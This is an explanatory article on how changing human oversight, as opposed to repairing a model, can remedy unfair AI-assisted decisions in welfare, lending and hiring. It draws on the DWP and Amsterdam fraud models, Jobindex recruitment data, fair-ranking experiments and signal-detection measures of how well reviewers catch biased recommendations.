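# Changing human oversight as a remedy for unfair AI-assisted decisions

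## What does it mean to treat unfairness by changing human oversight?

Courts, welfare offices, police forces and lenders use statistical models to help decide who gets bail, a benefit payment or a loan. In many of these settings, the model produces a recommendation (a score, a flag or a proposed decision), and a reviewer with authority over the case sees it before making the final decision about what happens to the person. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, override or stop the model's recommendations. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge such arrangements by whether they make harm less likely and less severe.

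When final decisions treat one group worse than another, an organisation can change the model or the human oversight. Model repair changes the model's data, what it predicts, its training or the threshold at which it raises a flag. Changing the oversight design leaves the model alone and alters what reviewers see, when they see it, what they may do and how their work is checked.

### One claim, from data to appeal

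The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and an advance is an early payment to someone who has claimed it and is waiting for the first regular payment. DWP's public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the route a request takes.

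Suppose a woman asks for an advance. Her claim data go to the model, which returns the probability that her request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier advances, so the first places to intervene are the data (which past cases it learns from) and the target (what counted as fraud in them). Leaving out a sensitive item does not guarantee fairness, because other facts in a claim can stand in for it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department had satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Yet the department's own fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that non-UK nationals were 2.27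 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged.

A threshold then turns the probability into a flag. DWP withholds most technical details, but Amsterdam has disclosed details of "Smart Check", a similar model for welfare applications. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register lists it as using 15 data points. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it sent any application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. In the British case, if the woman's score is low and no other fraud control flags her request, she will normally have the money the same day. If her score is high, the request waits for an employee. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP denied using AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The flag on an advance instead leads to a check before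 payment.

The organisation next chooses what the reviewer will see on screen. DWP's employee sees no risk rating and is not told that a model sent the case. The department also mixes in control cases, some of which the model rated low risk, so that being sent for review is weaker evidence against a claimant. Another office might show the score, add an explanation, or ask for the reviewer's own judgment first.

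The reviewer looks at the available evidence and approves or declines. Time, training, access to evidence and the authority to disagree all affect this decision, and an organisation can change each of them. Being flagged burdens even people who are approved. In Britain, claimants whom the model flags and the reviewer approves wait a median of one extra day. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

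If the reviewer refuses the advance, the woman can appeal as she could against any payment decision, or apply again. DWP has no separate appeal process for cases the model flagged. An appeal could therefore correct one refusal without anyone learning that the model selects too many people like her, unless DWP traces successful appeals back to the model's flags.

### Where model repair ends and oversight begins

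Amsterdam tried to repair its model without changing what investigators saw or did. The first model wrongly flagged people with migration backgrounds more often than others, so the city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less. The gap nearly vanished in tests, but a new one appeared in the opposite direction during a live pilot between June and August 2023. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than those without it, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city shelved the project that November.

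Changing a model's threshold is partly model repair and partly a change to human oversight. It leaves every score the same, but the same claim may now get a different recommendation, so it can be counted as model repair. It also changes how many cases reach a person. In Amsterdam's training data, caseworkers had labelled more than half of the cases worth investigating, while the old manual process flagged about 7 percent of the people it covered. The pilot flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but not the reversed bias.

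Defaults are also a borderline case. A default is a recommendation that takes effect unless someone acts to change it. DWP holds a flagged request until an employee decides. If it instead refused flagged requests after three days unless an employee stepped in, every backlog would turn into refusals, but nothing inside the model would change. Defaults therefore belong to oversight design, even though changing one can change as many final decisions as retraining does.

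### Four measures that can disagree

A disparity is a difference between groups, either in decisions or in error rates, and much confusion comes from not saying which. For example, a hypothetical agency has 200 claimants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, one in ten claims in the low-risk band and six in ten in the high-risk band are false. The agency pays everyone in the low-risk band and refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

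| Group and risk band | Claimants | Sound claims | False claims | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low risk | 80 | 72 | 8 | Paid |
| A, high risk | 20 | 8 | 12 | Refused |
| B, low risk | 40 | 36 | 4 | Paid |
| B, high risk | 60 | 24 | 36 | Refused |

- The gap in decision rates compares how much of each group the agency refuses. It refuses 20 of 100 people in A and 60 of 100 in B, a gap of 40 percentage points.
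- The gap in false positive rates looks only at people with sound claims. The agency wrongly refuses 8 of 80 in A (10 percent) and 24 of 60 in B (40 percent), so the gap is 30 points.
- The gap in false negative rates looks only at people with false claims. The agency wrongly pays 8 of 20 in A (40 percent) and 4 of 40 in B (10 percent). That is 30 points again, and group A gets the benefit of the leniency.
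- The gap among people of equal risk compares A and B inside each band. It is zero, since the agency treats everyone in a band alike.

A defender of the agency would cite the last figure as evidence that the agency holds everyone to one standard. An honest claimant in group B would answer that she is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as an honest claimant in group A. Both are right about the numbers, and the agency cannot easily satisfy both. Suppose it evens out the refusal rates by refusing only 20 of B's 60 high-risk claimants, picked at random. On average, B's false positive rate falls to about 13 percent, close to A's, but its false negative rate rises to 70 percent. High-risk claimants in A are then certain to be refused, while those in B have a one-in-three chance of refusal.

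When groups differ in their underlying rates, several attractive measures of fairness typically cannot all be satisfied at once. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a Harvard workshop chaired by David Parkes and Rakesh Vohra, reviews the proofs. The participants stressed that the result applies to any decision process, including one that people run without a model. Changing human oversight therefore does not remove the need to choose a measure of fairness.

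Fairness measures also give conflicting results in real cases. Amsterdam's first model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. Yet flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken (40 percent against 33). DWP compares how often the model flags a group with how often a reviewer then refuses payment. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and flags on them were 0.97 times as likely to end in refusal, which was not a significant difference. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but flags on them were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. This looks more like a fault in the model, which the department chose to retrain.

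In its second measure, DWP counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refuses payment. If reviewers were quicker to doubt foreign claimants, their refusals would make the model's flags on those claimants look accurate. False positive and false negative rates have the same weakness when the only record of the truth is an earlier human decision.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and override

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. For example, a screening model marks a man's claim as high risk because he receives money every month. Documents in the file show that the money is his sister repaying a loan, but the reviewer refuses the claim anyway. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. For example, the model flags a claim that lists the same bank account as five others, but the reviewer is persuaded by a good letter and pays a fraudster.

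An override is any final decision that departs from the recommendation. The reviewer who wrongly paid the fraudster overrode the recommendation, and a reviewer who read the sister's papers and rightly paid the man would have done so too, so a count of overrides cannot show whether oversight is working. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly criticize two common research measures, how often people agree with the advice and how often they switch to it, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

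The effect on fairness depends on which refusals reviewers override. Suppose the invented agency treats its 60 refusals in group B as recommendations, and reviewers override 12 of them. If all 12 people have sound claims, B's false positive rate halves, from 40 to 20 percent. If all 12 have false claims, the rate stays at 40 percent and no honest claimant is better off. In both cases the override rate is the same and the refusal rate falls from 60 to 48 percent. The second case also closes the gap in false negative rates, because B's rises to 40 percent and matches A's. An agency that tracked only these three measures could mistake the second case for a success.

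Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who first judged a case correctly and then switched to follow wrong advice. This definition isolates the harm done by the advice because it excludes people who would have made the same mistake alone, but it requires a record of the first judgment. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this record by having people decide before they saw the advice. An office that shows the recommendation from the start has no such record and can measure over-reliance only by the broader definition.

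### Approving, stepping in, reviewing in aggregate

"A human makes the decision" can describe quite different jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop reviews results in aggregate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the first two more sharply by what happens if the person does nothing. No decision is issued when every case needs approval, but the process continues by default when the person only steps in on exceptions.

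A gate can be an empty formality, even though it sounds safer. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging, is not overseeing anything. They would reserve the word "oversight" for people who are prepared and empowered to correct the process, which is a stricter use than most. In November 2026 DWP was testing another model, to select Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported DWP's assurance that staff will make all decisions. That assurance establishes that there is a gate, but how well the gate works depends on the conditions of the human review, some of which the law now regulates.

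Reviewing cases one at a time also makes disparities hard to detect. A reviewer handling the 24 honest claimants in group B won't find a gap between groups in any single file. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of group fairness to longer-term oversight, which uses data from many decisions and can lead to retraining or to changes in the task itself. DWP's comparison of nationalities and ages is an example. However, of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, the department could analyse only age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. And by the time a yearly analysis finds a gap, the people affected have already received their decisions.

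### Where the idea came from

Engineers and psychologists were studying how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industry decades before benefits officers were given risk scores. That work produced the term automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. Experiments on when people rely on automation followed, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites examples from 1992 onwards. Researchers in this tradition worried mostly about errors and accidents, and paid little attention to which groups the errors affected.

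Research on fair machine learning, by contrast, compared groups closely, but in the model's output rather than in people's decisions. Participants in the Harvard workshop of May 2019 objected that decision makers weigh a model's output along with other things. Unless people follow the output strictly, a fair output might not lead to fair decisions, and an unfair one might not leave people worse off than before the model was introduced. Their evidence included an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people departed from risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race.

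Studies of people making decisions with AI have multiplied. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers, on tasks ranging from predicting reoffending to ranking pop songs and counting jellybeans. Participants seldom did such work for a living. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's later review, they were novices.

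## Does the unfairness come from the model or from how people use it?

A group can be refused more often because the model recommends refusing its members more often, because reviewers accept those recommendations more readily, or because reviewers refuse more of the people the model cleared. An organisation with the right records can work out how much each of these contributes to a gap in final decisions.

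### Splitting a gap in final decisions

For any group, the share of people who receive an adverse decision is:

adverse decision rate = r × a + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the share of the group for whom the model recommends an adverse decision, a is the share of those recommendations that reviewers accept, and f is the share of favourable recommendations that reviewers overturn. The first term covers people refused on the model's recommendation, and the second covers those refused against it. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of records, whatever the reviewers' reasons.

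Suppose an agency finds these rates in its files:

| Group | r | a | f | Final adverse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 5% | 24.5% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |

In group A, 21 percent of people are refused on the model's recommendation (0.30 × 0.70), and 3.5 percent are refused although the model recommended approval (0.70 × 0.05). In group B, the figures are 36 and 6 percent. The gap between the groups' total refusal rates is 17.5 percentage points.

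The agency can now calculate the effect of each remedy. If it changed the model so that r was 35 percent in both groups, and reviewers carried on as before, it would refuse 27.75 percent of A and 38 percent of B, a gap of 10.25 points. If it left the model alone and got reviewers to treat both groups alike, with a at 80 percent and f at 7.5 percent, it would refuse 29.25 percent of A and 36.5 percent of B, a gap of 7.25 points. Changing the oversight is the more promising remedy here, because the reviewers contribute more to the gap than the model does.

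Both calculations use the midpoint between the groups, so the two remaining gaps add up to exactly 17.5 points. Of the 10.25 points that reviewers contribute, 7 come from accepting adverse recommendations more readily for group B and 3.25 from overturning favourable ones more often. Other reference points change the figures a little. The remaining gap would be 6.5 points if reviewers treated B as they now treat A, and 8 points if they treated A as harshly as they now treat B, though the second change would help nobody in B.

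Repairing the model alone could also close the whole gap, but only if the model flagged about 18 percent of group B while still flagging 30 percent of group A. More lenient recommendations for B would then offset the reviewers' harsher treatment of that group. If the reviewers later began to treat B as they treat A, A's refusal rate would be almost 8 points higher than B's.

The identity works for error rates as well as decision rates. If an agency applies it only to people with sound claims, it gets each group's false positive rate, split in the same way. This is usually more useful than splitting decision rates, but it is harder because the agency has to know whose claims were sound.

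A gap can also open after the final decision, and the identity does not measure it. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, give the example of a housing agency that hands out rent vouchers. Even if the agency treats two groups alike, one group may have more trouble finding a home with a voucher. Equal housing would then require giving that group more vouchers, so the agency has to decide whether to aim for equal decisions or equal results.

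### What an organisation has to record

To calculate r, a and f, and to interpret them, an organisation needs:

- the recommendation in every case, including the favourable ones, along with the score, the threshold and the version of the model (without the favourable recommendations there is no f);
- what the reviewer saw and when, because a reviewer who decided before opening the score did not accept anything;
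- the final decision, who made it, and the reason for any override;
- the group each person belongs to, which can sit in a separate file if reviewers should not see it;
- what happened next, such as a repaid loan, a successful appeal or a proven fraud.

Group membership is often missing from the data. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. That also made it harder to check whether recruiters were treating women fairly. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) had to infer gender from first names, using about 600,000 pairs of names and genders that people had reported earlier. In tests, the method assigned a gender to 94.5 percent of people and was almost always right, but it would be of little use for inferring disability or age.

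Kaya and Bogers compared stages of recruitment across 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, using data with gender filled in. For each job, a model recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through the list before searching the CV database themselves, or go straight to searching. The table gives a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means parity.

| Candidates | Ratio |
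|---|---|
| The model's top picks, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| People found by searching after looking at the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |

The disparity was largest in the model's recommendations, and recruiters then reduced it, the reverse of what happened at the invented agency. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

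The comparison between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it is weaker evidence. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, partly based on the job's industry and how hard the job seemed. The model's top picks were slightly more balanced for the jobs where they looked (0.710) than for all jobs, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap. The ratio also counts every available CV, whatever the person's occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower it without any recruiter passing over a qualified woman. Jobindex also does not know whom employers hired.

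### Why unequal overrides do not prove bias

In the invented agency, reviewers accept 70 percent of adverse recommendations for group A and 90 percent for group B. Reviewers who treat everyone alike could produce these same rates, even though they look like harsher treatment of B.

In a hypothetical example, flagged claims are either borderline or clear, and reviewers refuse half of the borderline claims and all of the clear ones, regardless of group. Of 30 flagged claims in group A, 18 are borderline and 12 are clear, so reviewers refuse 21, or 70 percent. Of 40 flagged claims in group B, 8 are borderline and 32 are clear, so reviewers refuse 36, or 90 percent. The refusal rates differ only because a larger share of group B's flagged claims are clear.

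Equal override rates can also mislead. The flags from Amsterdam's first model were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, so careful investigators would have cleared flagged Dutch applicants more often. Clearing both groups at the same rate would have suggested a problem with the reviews.

The same caution applies to comparisons over time. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from Queen's University in Canada, warns that a disparity that widens after an organisation adopts a model does not by itself show where the unfairness comes from. The cause may be the model, the reviewers, or a change in who applies.

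Comparing overrides among cases with similar evidence can help an agency tell whether the unfairness comes from the model or from how people use it. Researchers can go further in an experiment, where they control what people see. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* reports that participants in Green and Chen's experiment were more likely to go above the risk score when the defendant was black. But these comparisons do not establish which overrides were correct, because that requires knowing how the cases turned out.

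### The outcomes nobody sees

An organization often cannot know what would have happened if it had decided differently. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases them, and an employer learns how well someone works only if it hires them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses these three examples to explain selective labels, the problem that a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The problem also arises in child protection, where agencies see some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for the reports they choose to investigate (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023).

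Overrides are hard to judge because repayment is observed only for applicants who receive loans, a problem known as selective labels. Say a model recommends refusing 100 loan applicants, reviewers override it for 10 of them, and 9 of those 10 repay. The reviewers did not pick those 10 at random. They may have seen a new employment contract or spoken to the applicant's landlord, so the 90 percent repayment rate can't be assumed to hold for all 100. Nobody knows whether the other 90 would have repaid, so the share of the 100 who would have repaid could be anywhere between 9 and 99 percent.

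Statistical corrections can narrow that range if the records contain whatever the reviewers relied on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the data may support only a range of possible answers when decision-makers saw things that the records leave out. A single estimate becomes possible if the recorded facts account for who was approved and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The second condition often fails. If reviewers have never lent to a certain kind of applicant, reweighting the others cannot supply the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections often fail even when the records omit nothing.

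One proposal is to fill in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable when the experts agree because the answer is obvious, but if they share a prejudice, the method would record that prejudice as fact. Disagreement can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on officials differing in whom they would approve. If a strict and a lenient loan officer handle similar cases, the lenient officer's extra loans give some idea of whether the applicants the strict officer refused would have repaid.

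The most direct solution is to approve some people at random. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* cites a proposal for lenders to approve everyone with a high enough score and a random selection of those below it. A lender might accept the cost of some bad loans to learn whether those applicants repay, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random.

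### When reviewers react to the repaired model

The forecast that repairing the model would leave a gap of 10.25 points assumed that a and f would stay the same afterwards. They may change even if reviewers keep the same standards.

In group B, 8 of the 40 flagged claims are borderline and 32 are clear. Suppose the agency repairs the model so that it no longer flags 5 of the borderline claims. If reviewers go by the evidence and still refuse half of all borderline claims, flagged or not, they refuse 42 people in 100, as they did before the repair. But the refusal rate rises from 90 to about 96 percent for flagged claims (a) and from 10 to about 13 percent for unflagged claims (f), so an auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that reviewers had turned against group B.

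Reviewers might always follow the model's flag, in which case repairing the model would change final decisions in the same way. An experiment for the European Commission tested how far professionals correct biased recommendations. Recommendations can also change what reviewers believe about a group, and then making the model fairer can make final decisions less fair.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows how this can happen with a common repair, removing group membership from the model. In the paper's setup, a reviewer estimates a number for each person, such as a test score. She knows each person's group and wants to be accurate, but she starts with a mistaken belief about the groups.

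Say she believes that group A averages 60 points and group B averages 50, a gap of 10. The true averages are 61 and 59, a gap of 2. Three more numbers determine how she learns:

- σ² = 100 is the variance of individual scores around their group's average;
- τ² = 25 is the variance of her belief about each group's average, a measure of how unsure she is;
- n = 40 is the number of past cases behind the model's prediction, half from each group.

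A prediction that doesn't use group membership gives her the average of all 40 past scores, about 60. She had expected 55, so she raises her estimates for both groups by the same amount, to about 64.2 and 54.2. The gap between them stays at 10 because a pooled average contains no information about how far apart the groups are.

A group-aware prediction gives her the average for the person's own group, about 61 or 59. She combines it with what she believed before, and her estimates become about 60.8 and 57.5. In general, the expected gap in her decisions is:

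(σ² × believed gap + (n/2) × τ² × true gap) ÷ (σ² + (n/2) × τ²)

With these numbers, the gap is (100 × 10 + 20 × 25 × 2) ÷ (100 + 20 × 25) = 2,000 ÷ 600, or about 3.3. This is a weighted average of what she believed (10) and what is true (2), with five-sixths of the weight on the truth. With 400 past cases, the gap would shrink to about 2.1. Under the blind prediction, it would stay at 10 however many cases the agency collected.

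Their formulas also give each arrangement's accuracy. In the table, extra error is the average squared error minus 100. That 100 comes from differences between individuals, and no prediction here could remove it.

| Prediction | How it is used | Gap between groups | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to group | Applied automatically | 0 | 3.5 |
| Group-aware | Applied automatically | 2 | 5.0 |
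| Blind to group | Given to the reviewer | 10 | 18.4 |
| Group-aware | Given to the reviewer | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The blind version of the model is more equal and more accurate on its own, but the reviewer's decisions are more equal and more accurate with the group-aware version, so which version someone would choose depends on whether they audit the model alone or look at the reviewer's decisions.

Gillis and colleagues prove more generally that the gap reverses in large samples, but their result rests on strong assumptions. One is that the reviewer overestimates the difference between groups. If she believed the gap was 2 when it was really 10, the group-aware prediction would widen the gap in her decisions to about 8.7. She also has to be willing to learn. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* distinguishes statistical discrimination, in which people use group membership as a clue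 to something else, from taste-based discrimination, in which they prefer one group. Better information may correct a mistaken belief, but it won't change the decisions of a reviewer who already knows the facts and dislikes one group.

The model also assumes that the reviewer sees one prediction at a time, understands how much data lies behind it and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Real reviewers see hundreds of predictions and might notice a pattern. Another assumption is that the past data are unbiased. If earlier examiners marked group B down unfairly, a group-aware prediction would reproduce their prejudice, and a blind one might be better. Finally, the reviewer in the model gives an estimate on a scale, whereas most decisions in courts and welfare offices are yes or no. Gillis and colleagues expect the main lesson to apply to yes-or-no decisions too, but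 they have not proved it.

### An experiment with maths scores

Gillis and colleagues also tested the idea on people, in an experiment they describe as preliminary and incomplete. They recruited 1,241 participants online, who made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a group of earlier test-takers. Some participants saw an average for men and women combined, while others saw one for only the test-taker's own gender. More accurate guesses earned more money.

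In the data, women had done better than men on average. Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better. Among those who saw separate averages for women and men, the difference between their guesses for the two groups was indistinguishable from zero. This fits the theory, since information about gender moved people away from a mistaken belief.

However, the effect did not come from participants rating women below similar men. Fewer of the women in the original data had a four-year college degree, so the researchers added profiles of educated women to balance the two genders. For the main result, they weighted the profiles to match the original population. Without the weights, participants who saw combined averages rated women and men of similar age and education about equally. Separate averages led participants to rate women higher than similar men, which was more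 accurate but widened the gap in ratings between similar people.

The theory measures fairness by the gap between similar people, and the experiment moved that gap in the wrong direction. Participants had misjudged how education relates to maths scores among women and among men. The weighted result still matters to an organisation that cares about average treatment across a population, but it is not evidence that group-aware predictions make people treat similar men and women more alike.

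Gillis summed up the experiment more cautiously in a 2025 talk, also titled *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. According to the 2023 abstract, gender-specific predictions reduced average disparities. In the 2025 abstract, Gillis concludes only that excluding protected characteristics "can have unintended consequences for fairness", which holds under either weighting of the profiles.

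Another option is to hide group membership from the reviewer. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry. According to WIA Report's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Narrow the Gender Gap in STEM Fields* (2023), human resources professionals who knew the applicants' gender scored women "substantially lower" than men for a web designer's job. Those who did not know the applicants' gender rated men and women equally, and so did those who saw an AI system's evaluations before making their own recommendations. Recruiters cannot apply a belief about a group if they cannot tell who belongs to it, but group membership is easier to hide on a written application than in a courtroom.

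### What the law allows

Even where a group-aware prediction would help, an organisation may not be free to use one. US federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. However, *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* notes that US law permits certain forms of statistical discrimination if the decision-maker can prove that decisions would be statistically worse without the information. Gillis and colleagues do not argue that their result settles the legal question, and they acknowledge there may be ethical reasons to leave group membership out.

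Similarly, removing close substitutes for group membership, such as a postcode in a segregated city, may make the model's output more equal while depriving reviewers of information that could correct a false belief.

In Europe, data protection law can restrict the use of sensitive information at an earlier stage. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024) point out that most methods for making rankings of people fairer need sensitive characteristics, and that legal constraints limit their use in practice. To work around this, Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023), in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, propose training a model on altered candidate profiles that produce a more diverse ranking. The trained model then does not need the sensitive characteristics of the people it ranks. Such a model would still be blind in the sense that matters to Gillis and colleagues,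 because a reviewer could not tell from its ranking how the groups differ.

### Do fairer rankings change who is hired?

Hiring offers the most direct evidence on what happens when an organisation makes a model's output more equal but does not change how people use it. Recruitment sites often rank candidates, and a fair ranking moves members of an underrepresented group higher.

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and participants picked their top four in order of preference. Some saw TaskRabbit's own ranking, some a random order and some a fair ranking. The table shows how often their first choice was a woman.

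| Job | TaskRabbit's ranking | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The fair ranking helped women, although shuffling the list at random achieved at least half of the improvement in each job. The effect was much smaller over all four choices, where the share of women rose from 23.3 to 28.5 percent for moving jobs and from 29.9 to 32.4 percent for event staffing. The fair ranking mostly moved women up among the people participants would have picked anyway, which matters a great deal when hiring one person but less when hiring four.

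The fair ranking also had less effect when the women on the list had completed far fewer jobs than the men. Some participants applied their own ideas of fairness: they knowingly favoured men for one job and made up for it in another. Changing the ranking for one job could therefore affect whom the same employer picks for the next.

Changing who appears on the list has similarly mixed effects. *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) tested lists with equal numbers of men and women. For some professions, participants then showed no bias. Only 5.3 percent of orthopaedic surgeons are women, for example, but participants choosing from a balanced list of surgeons did not favour men. For other professions, participants' preference for one gender outweighed any change in the list.

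In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) studied European and non-European candidates in an online experiment and interviewed 12 professional recruiters. They found that giving both groups equal visibility in a ranking did not necessarily lead to equal shortlisting. Shortlisting also depended on the task, the screen on which recruiters viewed candidates, and the recruiters' strategies and assumptions.

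A balanced shortlist can fail even when the people making the final choice are unbiased. Suppose 70 men and 30 women of equal ability apply for ten jobs, and a screening model shortlists the ten best men and the ten best women. The average shortlisted woman scores lower because the list includes the top third of the women but only the top seventh of the men. If the hiring manager judges by the same criteria as the model and hires the ten best, she will pick seven men and three women, as she would have without the shortlist. An auditor applying the identity would find that she rejected 30 percent of the shortlisted men and 70 percent of the shortlisted women, and might well accuse her of bias.

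Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that the closer the manager's criteria are to the model's, the less a balanced shortlist achieves. They used records of about 799,000 applications to eight US technology companies to estimate the size of this effect. In jobs where women were the minority of applicants, women made up 31 percent of applicants, and they estimate that women would make up 50 percent of a balanced shortlist but only 41 percent of finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, where women made up 23 percent of applicants, they estimate that women would make up 36 percent of finalists.

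Companies cannot require managers to hire equal numbers of men and women, because US employment law prohibits hiring quotas. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose changing the shortlist again. Their alternative model predicts how the manager will rate each candidate and picks men and women whom she is likely to rate about equally. In simulations, this method led to more women being hired than any other they tested, with little loss of quality.

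These estimates assume that managers would keep judging candidates as before. A manager who suspects that women are on the list only to balance it might start rating them lower. In *Can exploratory algorithms reduce discrimination in hiring?*, Baumann and Kübler (2025) registered an experiment that can detect such reactions and is planned to run until August 2026. It records how many men and women managers hire, how often managers follow the algorithm's recommendation, and what they believe about the abilities of each group.

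## Do reviewers notice and correct biased recommendations?

Reviewers see one file at a time, so they cannot see a gap between groups, which appears only when many files are compared. Organisations still often count on them to catch a biased model's mistakes.

A reviewer would have to remember many cases to find such a gap. The invented agency's model recommends refusing 30 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Even if she kept a perfect tally, a reviewer would need about 175 cases from each group before a ten-point gap counted as statistically significant. She would then know that the groups' rates differ, but not which recommendations were wrong.

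Some unfair recommendations can be recognized from individual cases. An explanation may list the applicant's nationality as a factor against him, or two nearly identical applicants may get different scores. Reviewers can correct these recommendations if they can tell them apart from the rest.

### Measuring whether reviewers can tell

How often a reviewer overrides recommendations depends both on how well she distinguishes unfair recommendations from fair ones and on how willing she is to override any recommendation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments based on uncertain evidence, separates these two factors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives recognising a face and deciding whether a defendant is guilty as examples of such judgments.

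Here, a hit is an override of an unfair recommendation, and a false alarm is an override of a fair one. The reviewer's discernment is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A reviewer who overrides fair and unfair recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. A separate number, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], measures her caution about overriding and falls as she becomes more willing to override.

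Suppose a reviewer overrides 40 percent of unfair recommendations and 20 percent of fair ones. Her employer then warns her that the model may be biased.

| | Unfair recommendations overridden | Fair recommendations overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| After the warning | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

The warning made her more suspicious of every recommendation but no better at picking out the unfair ones. The fall in d′ is too small to show that she got worse, since with 100 recommendations of each kind, each estimate of d′ would have a standard error of nearly 0.2. If she had learned to recognise unfair recommendations, she might have overridden 60 percent of them and still only 20 percent of the fair ones, which would give a d′ of about 1.1.

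Whether a warning about bias does more good than harm depends on how common unfair recommendations are. After a warning, a reviewer might overturn an additional 20% of both the fair and the unfair recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are unfair, she corrects 20 more of them but also overturns 180 more fair ones. If 500 are unfair, she corrects 100 more and wrongly overturns 100 more.

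Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They argue that oversight is effective only if people detect errors reliably and intervene effectively. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and add that people can miss the cues because of poor attention, motivation or training.

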